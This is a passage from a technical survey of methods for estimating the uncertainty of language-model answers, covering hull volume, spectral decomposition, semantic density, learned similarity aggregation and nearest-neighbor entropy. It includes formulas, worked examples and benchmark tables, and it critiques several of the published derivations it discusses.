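$$H_G = \frac{1}{d} \ln(\text{volume of the hull} + \varepsilon),$$

where $d$ is the hull's dimension. Phillips and colleagues used 20 answers, 15 dimensions and 16 archetypes.

The justification given for using volume is a theorem that a distribution confined to a region of volume $V$ has a differential entropy of at most $\ln V$, reached only if the distribution is uniform. Actual entropy can be far below this limit. A hull depends on its outermost points, not on how many answers lie at each one. If the archetypes fit the answers exactly, nineteen identical answers and one outlier have the same hull as ten copies of each of those two answers.

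Phillips and colleagues also prove that, in $m$ dimensions, a parallelepiped has $m!$ times the volume of the hull with the same edges, and they conclude that semantic volume inflates uncertainty. But a fixed factor only adds a constant to the logarithm, which doesn't change how the questions rank. A more important difference is that their volume uses the edges between archetypes, while semantic volume uses vectors from the origin.

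Repeated answers are also a problem here, because 16 archetypes can span 15 dimensions only if at least 16 of the 20 answers are distinct. With fewer distinct answers, the 15-dimensional volume is 0, and with the suggested $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-12}$ the formula gives every such question the same score, −1.84.

The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four models used in the experiments: GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. MedicalQA and K-QA are medical datasets that call for longer answers.

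| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Semantic volume | Geometric volume | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| ScienceQA | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MedicalQA | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| K-QA | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Geometric volume beat semantic entropy in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, winning seven of eight with the two GPT models but only three of eight with Qwen3 and Llama. Semantic volume did much worse than in its original test. Semantic entropy beat it in 14 of 16 combinations, including all four on TriviaQA, where Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage for semantic volume. Phillips and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but they used the same number of samples as Li and colleagues and an encoder from the same family. The main change was the answering model, and a higher rate of repeated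 answers from larger models could explain part of the reversal.

The number of archetypes seems to matter little. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.753 with 4, 8, 12 or 16 of them. It fell to 0.692 with two dimensions instead of 15, and to 0.705 with five samples instead of 20.

Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when a model is confidently wrong. Their example is Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, where picking a better answer from the samples didn't help because nearly all the samples were wrong when the first answer was wrong. But geometric volume had its highest AUROC, 0.82, on this same model and dataset, so the wrong answers must often have differed from one another. Qwen3-8B is therefore better described here as lacking the right answer than as being sure of a wrong one.

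### Separating an unclear question from missing knowledge

Sampled answers may spread because the question has several reasonable readings or because the model doesn't know the answer, and all these scores combine the two. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) try to separate them in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*. Their example of an ambiguous question is "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could be about teams or players.

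Their method, spectral uncertainty, first generates several clarified versions of the question and then samples several answers to each. It builds a kernel matrix from the embeddings of all the answers and computes its von Neumann entropy, the entropy of the scaled eigenvalues. It does the same for the answers to each version separately. If $Y$ is an answer and $W$ is a clarified version, then

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{VNE}(Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_W\,[\mathrm{VNE}(Y \mid W)]}_{\text{missing knowledge}} + \underbrace{\text{remainder}}_{\text{unclear question}}.$$

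The first term on the right is the average spread that remains once the question is clear. The remainder, called Holevo information in quantum theory, measures how much the answers change from one version of the question to another. It can't be negative, because von Neumann entropy is concave. Hou and colleagues used the same split in 2024 with ordinary entropy, assigning each answer to exactly one group.

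To see how the split works, suppose there are two clarified versions with two answers each, and different answers have a similarity of 0.

| Answers | Total | Missing knowledge | Unclear question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yankees" twice for teams, "Yogi Berra" twice for players | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| "Yankees" and "Dodgers" once each for both versions | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

In the first case, a system could ask the user what they meant, and in the second, it could look up the answer. Walha and colleagues report that the total detects wrong answers better than earlier methods, and that the remainder is better at detecting ambiguous questions.

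If the model that writes the clarifications misses a valid reading of the question, the remainder can't include that reading. Small samples can also shift uncertainty from one part of the split to the other. Suppose a question is clear but the model can't answer it, and it gives 20 unrelated guesses, four for each of five clarified versions. The total entropy is $\ln 20 = 3.00$, but the entropy for each version can't exceed $\ln 4 = 1.39$. The remaining 1.61, more than half the total, is wrongly attributed to ambiguity in the question. A very narrow bandwidth would have the same effect on any 20 different answers, because it makes even close paraphrases count as unrelated.

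## Semantic density and other scores for a single answer

Kernel language entropy, average similarity and the volume scores each give one number for all the answers to a question. Users can tell from this number that the model is uncertain, but they can't use it to choose between two conflicting answers. Qiu and Miikkulainen designed semantic density to score one answer at a time. An answer scores high if the model puts most of its probability on answers with a similar meaning.

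### Why one number per question is not enough

A per-question score can't rank answers to the same question, which limits its AUROC when a study grades several answers per question. Suppose a model gives five right and five wrong answers to every question. The right and wrong answers then have the same distribution of scores, so every per-question score has an AUROC of 0.5, however well it measures spread. If instead a third of the questions get only right answers, a third get only wrong ones, and a third get half of each, the best possible per-question score reaches 0.94, while a perfect per-answer score reaches 1.

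The gap can be large. For LLaMA 13B on Natural Questions, Lin and colleagues report an AUARC of 47.7 out of 100 for a perfect ranking of the questions, which is the most any per-question score can achieve, and 57.7 for a perfect ranking of the individual answers.

### Reference answers and their weights

Semantic density scores a target answer by comparing it with a set of reference answers from the same model. Qiu and Miikkulainen generate the references with diverse beam search. Ordinary beam search builds several answers in parallel and keeps the most probable partial answers at each step. Diverse beam search divides the answers into groups and penalizes tokens just used in other groups. With ten groups of one answer each, the first answer always gets the most probable next token, and the penalty pushes the others toward different wordings.

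Random sampling would instead produce many repeats, and the share of repeats would show how probable each answer is. That takes many samples. Qiu and Miikkulainen avoid the cost by reading the probabilities directly from the model, so they need each distinct answer only once. If reference $y_i$ has $L_i$ tokens, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{\tilde p_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \tilde p_j}, \qquad \tilde p_i = p(y_i \mid x)^{1/L_i}.$$

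The exponent $1/L_i$ turns the product of the token probabilities into their geometric mean, the same length correction that semantic entropy often uses. When token probabilities are unavailable, the method can instead use the share of samples that repeat each answer, but this requires more sampling.

### From an ideal space to entailment probabilities

The formula for semantic density comes from kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate a probability density from data points. The method places a bump over each point and adds up the bumps, so the estimate is high where the points are crowded. "Kernel" here means the shape of the bump, and the formula doesn't use eigenvalues.

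Qiu and Miikkulainen first imagine an ideal encoder that takes the question into account and gives every answer a vector of length 1/2. Equivalent answers have the same vector, unrelated answers have vectors at right angles, and contradictory answers have opposite vectors. The distances are then 0, $\sqrt{2}/2$ and 1. For the bump they choose the Epanechnikov kernel, which theory favors for its low average squared error. In $D$ dimensions it is

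$$K(v) = \frac{\Gamma(2 + D/2)}{\pi^{D/2}}\left(1 - \lVert v \rVert^2\right) \quad \text{for } \lVert v \rVert \le 1,$$

and 0 at larger distances. The fraction in front gives the bump a total volume of 1. It equals 0.75 in one dimension and about $10^{382}$ in 512 dimensions, so scores from encoders of different sizes would not be comparable. Dropping it leaves the ranking of answers within any one space unchanged. The cutoff never applies either, because two vectors of length 1/2 are at most 1 apart. What remains is 1 minus the squared distance.

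The ideal space can't exist for some sets of answers. If "1998" contradicts both "1999" and "2001", each of those two needs the vector opposite to that of "1998". They would therefore have the same vector, although they contradict each other. This doesn't affect the actual scores, because the implementation uses no embeddings. Qiu and Miikkulainen judged existing encoders too poor at measuring similarity, so they estimate the squared distance from an entailment model's probabilities. The kernel value is then the similarity score described earlier, the probability of entailment plus half the probability of neutrality, and semantic density is

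$$\mathrm{SD}(y_* \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \left( p_{\text{entail}}(y_*, y_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_{\text{neutral}}(y_*, y_i) \right),$$

where $y_*$ is the target and each probability is an average over the two directions.

Semantic density is a likelihood-weighted average of how well the references agree with the target. It most closely resembles the degree score of Lin and colleagues, which is the average entailment probability between an answer and all the samples. But the degree score weights the samples equally and does not count neutrality toward agreement.

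Semantic density is a density only in a loose sense. It spreads the model's probability for each reference answer over nearby meanings and adds up the amount at the target answer. A rarely used wording can therefore score high if more probable answers mean the same thing. But the scores don't integrate to 1 over the semantic space, and the kernel is as wide as that space, so every reference adds to the score unless it fully contradicts the target. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to a literal density. Its method predicts a probability distribution over answer embeddings from the question and scores any candidate answer by the log-likelihood of its embedding.

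Because semantic density always lies between 0 and 1, Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest that users can set a fixed threshold for unreliable answers. The half credit for neutrality makes such a threshold harder to set. If a model gives ten equally weighted guesses that are unrelated to one another, each scores 0.55, because it matches itself and gets half credit from the other nine. An answer with half of the total weight scores only 0.50 if all the other references contradict it, so it would look slightly less reliable than the unrelated guesses.

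### A worked score

Suppose three references have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model has produced two answers to score. One paraphrases the most probable reference and the other the least probable.

| Reference weight | Kernel value, common answer | Kernel value, rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The common answer has a semantic density of

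$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.50 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.725,$$

and the rare one has 0.275. If the three references form three groups with these probabilities, semantic entropy is 0.90 for the question, whichever answer the user sees. The weights do all the work here, since with equal weights both answers would score 0.50. A score that ignores likelihood needs repeated samples to tell these two answers apart.

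In their experiments, Qiu and Miikkulainen also apply a temperature of 0.1 to the token probabilities after generation. This raises each probability to the tenth power, before any rescaling over the vocabulary. The tenth power would change the example's weights to about 0.999, 0.001 and 0, and the two scores to 0.95 and 0.05. At this temperature, semantic density mostly measures whether an answer agrees with the most probable reference, unless several references have nearly equal average token probabilities.

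### The original tests

Qiu and Miikkulainen tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, none of them instruction-tuned: two sizes of Llama 2, two of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and two Mixtral models. They took 990 to 1,800 questions from each of CoQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ. They also used the ten reference answers as targets, so each distinct answer to a question counted separately. They counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L with a reference solution exceeded 0.3, a lenient test that accepts some wrong answers.

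Semantic density had the highest AUROC in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The table averages the results over the seven models. Length-normalized likelihood is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities and does not involve comparing the answer to others.

| Dataset | Semantic density | Degree score | Length-normalized likelihood | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
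| CoQA | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| SciQ | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The wide gap between semantic density and semantic entropy mostly reflects the design of the test. Semantic entropy gives all the answers to a question the same score, and diverse beam search puts it at a further disadvantage. Even when a model knows an answer well, the diversity penalty forces it to produce alternatives, many of them wrong. Each distinct alternative then counts as much as the answer the model strongly prefers. A score based on an answer's own likelihood has a built-in advantage in this setting. For Llama 3 70B on TriviaQA, semantic density had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.663 for semantic entropy and 0.764 for the degree score. Likelihood alone also reached 0.828, so comparing the answers did not improve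 the AUROC for that model and dataset.

The degree score is a fairer comparison because it also scores each answer separately. Semantic density's average lead over it was about 0.05 on TriviaQA and SciQ, 0.04 on CoQA and less than 0.01 on Natural Questions. This comparison still favors semantic density somewhat, because the degree score normally relies on repeated answers to show which ones are common, and the references contained no repeats.

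Semantic density's two losses were both to the degree score, which scored 0.795 against 0.738 with Llama 3 8B on CoQA and 0.691 against 0.676 with Llama 2 70B on Natural Questions. Qiu and Miikkulainen found that the models' likelihoods were badly calibrated in both cases, which hurts semantic density but not the degree score, because the degree score ignores likelihood.

They also computed the AUROC separately for each beam group, so that each question contributed only one answer at a time. Semantic density still had the best and most stable results overall, so its lead over semantic entropy can't come entirely from several answers sharing a score. But they still computed semantic entropy from artificially varied references, not the random samples Kuhn and colleagues designed it for.

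Reducing the number of references from ten to four usually lowered performance only slightly. The sharp weights may explain this, since references after the first few would rarely have much influence. Semantic density still performed best overall when Qiu and Miikkulainen varied the ROUGE-L threshold from 0.1 to 1. On 500 one-sentence summaries, it had the highest AUROC for six of the seven models, but its average AUROC was only 0.62, compared with 0.61 for the degree score and 0.56 for semantic entropy.

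### Tests with one answer per question

*Why Don't You Know?* grades only the model's most probable answer to each question, which avoids the problem of shared scores. The table gives the AUROC for its 539 questions with a single correct answer and for their matched versions with several correct answers.

| Model | Semantic density, one correct answer | Semantic entropy, one correct answer | Semantic density, several | Semantic entropy, several |
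|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.872 | 0.807 | 0.763 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.799 | 0.804 | 0.700 | 0.738 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.750 | 0.767 | 0.745 | 0.761 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.882 | 0.847 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.731 | 0.601 | 0.620 |

On questions with one correct answer, semantic density's average lead is 0.03, compared with 0.15 in the original tests, and semantic entropy does slightly better on two of the five models. The questions and models differ too, so the change in grading may not explain the whole drop. The comparison is also rough for GPT-4.1, because it got only 28 of the 539 questions wrong. Asking GPT-4.1 for the probability that its answer was correct worked much better than either score, with an AUROC of 0.921.

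When a question has several correct answers, semantic density performs worse than semantic entropy on all five models. For example, a model asked to name a desert animal may spread its probability over many correct answers, so each has a low likelihood and little agreement from the others. Semantic density combines likelihood and agreement, so it gives these correct answers low scores. Its average PRR drops from 0.644 to 0.392, a larger drop than for any other method in the study except asking the model for a probability.

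A per-answer score can have an advantage even when a study grades only one answer per question. Suppose five of ten samples match the graded answer. Discrete semantic entropy is 0.69 if the other five all give one rival answer and 1.50 if they give five different answers, although the same number of samples match the graded answer in both cases. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, argue that semantic entropy therefore measures the wrong thing when the aim is to judge one answer.

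Their results for Gemma 3 4B help separate this effect from that of graded similarity. They averaged the entailment probabilities between random samples in two ways. Averaging over all pairs gave a PRR of 0.469 across six datasets, while averaging only the comparisons with the graded answer gave 0.630. Both scores use graded similarity, so the difference comes from focusing on one answer. The gain was modest on TriviaQA (0.682 to 0.755) and much larger on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied passages (0.311 to 0.626).

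This advantage doesn't always hold. On the single-answer questions in *Why Don't You Know?*, a similar average for the graded answer had a mean PRR of 0.511, below the 0.555 for the average over all pairs. The model's most probable answer usually belongs to the largest group, so when that answer is the one graded, a per-question score may already contain most of the same information.

### Learning how to combine the similarities

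Semantic density and the degree score both use fixed averages. Bhattacharjya and colleagues instead learn from labeled examples how an answer's similarities to the other samples relate to its correctness. They call the approach SIMBA, for similarity-based aggregation.

One version uses Bayes' rule. Let $s_{ik}$ be the similarity between answers $i$ and $k$, and let $p_0$ be the share of correct answers in the training data. Then

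$$P(i \text{ correct}) = \frac{p_0 \prod_{k \ne i} f_1(s_{ik})}{p_0 \prod_{k \ne i} f_1(s_{ik}) + (1 - p_0) \prod_{k \ne i} f_0(s_{ik})},$$

where $f_1$ and $f_0$ describe how similarities are distributed for correct and incorrect answers. Each is a beta distribution with two parameters, so the whole model has only five parameters to learn.

The products treat the similarities as independent evidence, but they are not independent. If 20 samples repeat one sentence, an answer's 20 similarities to them amount to one observation. With 30 samples, an answer has 29 similarities, and if each were only 1.5 times as likely for a correct answer as for an incorrect one, the formula would multiply the odds that the answer is correct by more than 100,000. The ranking of the answers may still be sound, but the probabilities become far too extreme.

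Another version trains a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on all of an answer's similarities without assuming that they are independent. Bhattacharjya and colleagues drew five samples at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5 and scored only those from the three lowest. Because the similarities are kept separate, the forest could learn that disagreement with a sample at temperature 0.25 is stronger evidence of a wrong answer than disagreement with one at 1.5, whereas a plain average treats the two the same.

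They measured similarity by the share of words two answers have in common, and they trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. The table compares the forest with the plain average, which is equivalent to the degree score with a different similarity function. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across five equal-sized bins of answers sorted by confidence, so lower is better.

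| Task and model | AUROC, average | AUROC, forest | Calibration error, average | Calibration error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.272 | 0.041 |
| CoQA, Granite 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.206 | 0.015 |
| Dialogue summaries, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| Dialogue summaries, Granite 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.086 | 0.060 |
| Database queries, Code Llama 34B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.238 | 0.036 |
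| Database queries, Granite 34B Code | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.070 | 0.034 |

The forest improves calibration in five of the six cases, often by a lot. An average similarity of 0.7 isn't meant as a 70% chance of being right, so any rescaling based on labeled data would produce some of this gain. Lin and colleagues likewise found that simple calibration made their per-answer scores match the actual chance of a correct answer. But rescaling that keeps the order of the answers can't raise AUROC, so the forest's AUROC gains come from using the similarities better.

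Bhattacharjya and colleagues describe the AUROC gains over their baselines as moderate. The gains are largest on CoQA, where the highest-scored answer to each question was correct only 37% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B. That is low for a model of this size, probably because the grading required a ROUGE-L above 0.5, and the forest may partly have learned which wordings pass. The Bayesian version matched the forest's AUROC on CoQA to within 0.01, but its calibration error reached 0.911 on summaries from Granite. Both versions require labeled examples from the same task, and the study doesn't test how well they transfer to another.

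### Beam search or random sampling

Fadeeva and colleagues tested whether beam search provides better reference answers than random sampling. Their main score, dissimilarity, is the average of 1 minus the entailment probability between the graded answer and each reference. The average gives random samples equal weight but weights beam search answers in proportion to their probability, much as semantic density does.

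Random sampling wastes many samples when answers are short, because it often draws the same answer again. With Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one when answers had two to four tokens, and about 17% did when answers had eight or more. Repeats give only a noisy estimate of an answer's probability, which the model's token probabilities give exactly.

Beam search has a different flaw, since it ignores every answer outside its $M$ beams. Suppose the beams hold a share $m$ of the model's probability, and the average dissimilarity inside them differs from that outside by $\Delta$. The beam estimate is then off by $(1-m)|\Delta|$. An average over $M$ random samples has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the dissimilarities. Beam search is therefore more accurate if

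$$(1 - m)\,|\Delta| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that this always holds when $m$ exceeds $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{M})$, or 0.842 for ten beams. Their derivation is mistaken because it uses the largest possible value of $\sigma$, 1/2, where a guarantee needs the smallest. Suppose the beams hold 90% of the probability and all agree with the graded answer, while the remaining 10% all disagree. The true dissimilarity is 0.1 and the beam estimate is 0, a squared error of 0.01. Ten random samples have a slightly lower expected squared error, $0.09/10 = 0.009$. The guarantee does hold when $m$ exceeds $M/(M+1)$, or 0.909 for ten beams, because $\sigma^2$ is at least $m(1-m)\Delta^2$. Only 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions passed even the lower threshold, so the support for beam search comes mainly from the experiments.

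Those experiments cover six question-answering datasets and six models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, each with and without instruction tuning). Beam search raised the average PRR of dissimilarity for all six models, by 0.001 to 0.046, though most of the gains are comparable to the reported margins of error. Beam search reached a high PRR on TriviaQA with three to five references, which fits the finding that semantic density usually needs only four.

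Semantic density's diverse beam search may not be the best choice. In a smaller test with 500 questions, two datasets and two models, the average PRR of dissimilarity was 0.61 with ordinary beam search, 0.59 with diverse beam search, and 0.56 with random sampling at temperature 1. The diverse search used the same penalty as semantic density, but five groups instead of ten. Forcing the answers to differ seems to replace some probable references with less probable ones.

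The benefit of beam search also depends on answer length. On TriviaQA and CoQA, Fadeeva and colleagues found clear gains for the shortest answers but almost none for answers of about seven tokens or more. When answers are longer, random samples rarely repeat, and ten beams cover less of what the model might write.

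## Nearest-neighbor entropy and entropy that counts similarity

Semantic density's formula comes from a method for estimating probability densities. Statisticians can also estimate entropy directly from the distances between data points. Nguyen and colleagues started from that idea when they designed semantic nearest neighbor entropy, a per-question score that needs only the similarities between answers. In practice, the score depends little on nearest neighbors. Apart from a constant, it equals an entropy that ecologists developed to measure species diversity.

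### Entropy from distances

Points drawn from a narrow distribution lie close together, and points drawn from a wide one lie far apart. In 1987, Kozachenko and Leonenko turned this into an estimate of entropy. Take $n$ independent samples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from a density $f$ in $d$ dimensions, and let $R_i$ be the distance from $x_i$ to the nearest other sample. A ball of radius $R_i$ around $x_i$ has volume $v_d R_i^d$, where $v_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and it just reaches one of the $n-1$ other points. The density there is therefore roughly

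$$f(x_i) \approx \frac{1}{(n-1)\,v_d\,R_i^d}.$$

Entropy is the average of $-\ln f$, so the estimate is

$$\hat H = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\left[(n-1)\,v_d\,R_i^d\right] + \gamma, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.577.$$

The constant $\gamma$ corrects for the randomness of the nearest distance. Delattre and Fournier (2016), in *On the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimator*, explain that the density times $(n-1)\,v_d R_i^d$ is approximately exponential with mean 1. The logarithm of such a variable averages $-\gamma$, so adding $\gamma$ cancels this.

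### Ten answers in hundreds of dimensions

The estimate works well in few dimensions. *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances* (Berrett, Samworth and Yuan, 2016) shows that, for large samples, it typically reaches the best possible accuracy only in three dimensions or fewer. The formula assumes that the density is nearly constant inside each ball. In many dimensions even the nearest neighbor is far away, so the ball covers a region where the density varies a lot. The resulting bias shrinks only as $n^{-2/d}$. In 500 dimensions, halving it takes $2^{250}$ (about $2 \times 10^{75}$) times as many samples.

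Corrections exist, but ten answers are too few for them. Berrett and colleagues combine the distances to the first, second and later neighbors, with weights that cancel the largest bias terms. In 500 dimensions there are 125 terms to cancel, but each of ten answers has only nine neighbors. Delattre and Fournier combine estimates from subsamples of different sizes. This multiplies the variance by about 35 even in four dimensions, and they doubt it is worth doing unless the sample is very large. *A non-parametric k-nearest neighbour entropy estimator* (Lombardi and Pant, 2015) drops the assumption that density is constant around each point. It is meant for data with many dimensions or strongly correlated coordinates.

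Sampled answers cause two further problems. If the model repeats an answer exactly, the distance is 0 and its logarithm is $-\infty$, which makes the whole estimate $-\infty$ whatever the other answers are. The formula also multiplies every log-distance by $d$. In 500 dimensions, making all the distances 1% longer adds 5.0 to the estimate, more than twice the full range of discrete semantic entropy for ten answers. Answers to one question probably vary in far fewer than 500 directions, which would ease the problem, but the estimate of that number would have to come from the same ten points.

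### From distances to similarities

Nguyen and colleagues kept the outline of the classical estimate, which takes the logarithm of each point's closeness to its neighbors and averages the results, but they left out the geometry. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of answers $i$ and $j$, semantic nearest neighbor entropy is

$$\mathrm{SNNE} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_{ij}/\tau},$$

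where $\tau$ is a positive number that sets the scale of the similarities.

To see the connection, drop the constants from the classical formula, which leaves the average of $\ln R_i$. If $e^{-s_{ij}}$ takes the place of the distance, $\ln R_i$ becomes minus the largest similarity between answer $i$ and any other. A maximum depends on one neighbor only. The expression

$$\tau \ln \sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}$$

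is a soft version of it, in which every answer counts but the closest ones count most. Dividing by $\tau$ and averaging gives the score. The dimension $d$ has disappeared, and repeated answers no longer cause trouble, because $e^{-s_{ij}}$ never reaches 0.

In case A, the four compatible dates, every answer has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.8 to the three others. At $\tau = 1$ the score is

$$-\ln\left(e^{1} + 3e^{0.8}\right) = -\ln 9.39 = -2.24.$$

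In case B, where the other similarities are 0.1, it is $-\ln 6.03 = -1.80$. Unlike the other entropies, this score takes negative values, and a lower value means more agreement. *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) applies this score to conversation. The study samples continuations of a speaker's unfinished turn after each new piece, and a more negative score means that what comes next is more constrained.

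Scores from different numbers of samples are not comparable. At $\tau = 1$, four identical answers score −2.39 and ten completely dissimilar answers score −2.46, so the ten dissimilar answers would look more certain than the four identical ones. Adding $\ln n + 1/\tau$ mostly fixes this, because complete agreement then scores 0 for any $n$.

### Semantic entropy as a special case

Nguyen and colleagues prove that their score generalizes semantic entropy. For the discrete version, choose the similarity function so that

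$$e^{s_{ij}/\tau} = \begin{cases} 1/n & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same group,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The inner sum for an answer in group $C_k$ is then the group's share of the samples, $|C_k|/n$. Each group contributes $|C_k|$ equal terms to the outer sum, so

$$\mathrm{SNNE} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{M} |C_k| \ln \frac{|C_k|}{n} = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{|C_k|}{n} \ln \frac{|C_k|}{n} = \mathrm{DSE}.$$

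Nobody would use this similarity function in practice, because it equals $-\tau \ln n$ within a group and $-\infty$ between groups. With the ordinary values of 1 and 0, the nearest-neighbor score only approximately matches discrete semantic entropy, and how closely depends on $\tau$. For groups of seven, two and one answers, discrete semantic entropy is 0.80. After adding $\ln n + 1/\tau$, the nearest-neighbor score is 0.80 at $\tau = 0.1$ but 0.37 at $\tau = 1$, because at the larger $\tau$ answers in different groups still count as partly similar.

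A weighted version uses the model's token probabilities. It replaces the factor $1/n$ in front of the logarithm with each answer's normalized probability $\bar p_i$:

$$\mathrm{WSNNE} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar p_i \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}.$$

It equals ordinary semantic entropy if $e^{s_{ij}/\tau}$ is $\bar p_j$ when answers $i$ and $j$ are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The similarity function itself must then include the probability of answer $j$, because the formula has no weights inside the logarithm.

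When the similarities come from an ordinary function, leaving out the inner weights can make the score insensitive to how probable each answer is. Suppose a model gives four unrelated answers with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Semantic entropy is 0.17, close to certainty, compared with 1.39 if the four are equally probable. The weighted nearest-neighbor score is the same in both cases because each answer is equally isolated, so all four logarithms are equal and the weights can't change their average.

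### Nearest neighbors at small and large $\tau$

The classical estimate never counts a point as its own neighbor. In semantic nearest neighbor entropy, the inner sum runs over all $j$, including $j = i$, so each answer's most similar neighbor is always itself. The same is true of the versions given by McCabe and colleagues and by Wang and Zhang (2026) in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*.

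A smaller $\tau$ gives higher similarities more weight, which emphasizes each answer's similarity to itself rather than to its nearest neighbors. The table gives the scores of cases A and B with and without the self-similarity term.

| $\tau$ | Case A | Case B | Case A, without self | Case B, without self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −100.00 | −100.00 | −81.10 | −11.10 |
| 0.1 | −10.34 | −10.00 | −9.10 | −2.10 |
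| 1 | −2.24 | −1.80 | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| 100 | −1.395 | −1.390 | −1.107 | −1.100 |

At $\tau = 0.01$, the published formula gives the two cases almost the same score. Every set of distinct answers scores almost exactly $-1/\tau$, and only answers with a similarity of 1 to each other lower the score further. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the score plus $\ln n + 1/\tau$ becomes the discrete entropy over groups of answers whose similarity to each other is 1. If similarity is measured by word overlap, this is an entropy over wordings, the kind of measure that semantic entropy was supposed to replace.

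An implementation that skips $j = i$ distinguishes the cases at every $\tau$. But a score based only on nearest neighbors would not distinguish five unrelated answers given twice each from ten identical answers, because every answer has an identical neighbor either way. Nearest-neighbor distance measures the spread of a continuous density well, since exact repeats don't occur there. Sampled answers tend to cluster, so a score for them needs to reflect how many other answers are close to each one.

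When $\tau$ is large, the exponentials are nearly linear, and the score becomes

$$\mathrm{SNNE} \approx -\ln n - \frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}.$$

It then ranks questions by the average similarity between their answers, as semantic embedding uncertainty does. Each answer's similarity to itself adds the same amount for every question, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Only intermediate values of $\tau$ give neighbors a special role, and at $\tau = 1$ that role is modest, because an identical answer gets 2.7 times the weight of a completely dissimilar one. Suppose one set of ten answers contains nine identical answers and one unrelated answer, while in a second set of ten every pair has a similarity of 0.8. Both sets have an average similarity of 0.8, but at $\tau = 1$ the first scores −3.16 and the second −3.12. The first looks slightly more certain because most of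 its answers have identical neighbors.

### An entropy from ecology

Ecologists faced the same problem with species that semantic entropy has with answers. Shannon entropy measures the diversity of an ecosystem from the relative numbers of each species, but it treats two species of one genus as no more alike than two from different families. Reeve, Leinster and colleagues (2014), in *How to partition diversity*, trace the solution through Ricotta and Szeidl, who proposed a similarity-sensitive version of Shannon entropy in 2006, to Leinster and Cobbold, who built a whole family of such measures around it. If $p_i$ is the share of species $i$ and $Z_{ij}$ is the similarity of two species, from 0 to 1 with $Z_{ii} = 1$, the entropy is

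$$H_Z(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln \sum_j Z_{ij}\, p_j.$$

The inner sum is the average similarity between species $i$ and a randomly drawn individual. A rare species is always surprising under Shannon entropy, but here it is surprising only if the species similar to it are rare too. Two equally common species have an entropy of $\ln(2/1.8) = 0.11$ if their similarity is 0.8, and the usual $\ln 2 = 0.69$ if it is 0.

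Semantic nearest neighbor entropy is this measure with a particular choice of $Z$. Let

$$Z_{ij} = e^{(s_{ij} - 1)/\tau},$$

which is 1 when $s_{ij} = 1$ and smaller otherwise. Then $e^{s_{ij}/\tau} = e^{1/\tau} Z_{ij}$, and giving each answer a share of $1/n$ leads to

$$\mathrm{SNNE} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\left( n\, e^{1/\tau} \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} Z_{ij} \right) = H_Z - \ln n - \frac{1}{\tau}.$$

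If the number of samples and $\tau$ are fixed, the last two terms are the same for every question, so the two scores have identical AUROCs. For example, in case A at $\tau = 1$, $H_Z$ is 0.15, and subtracting 1.39 and 1 gives −2.24 again.

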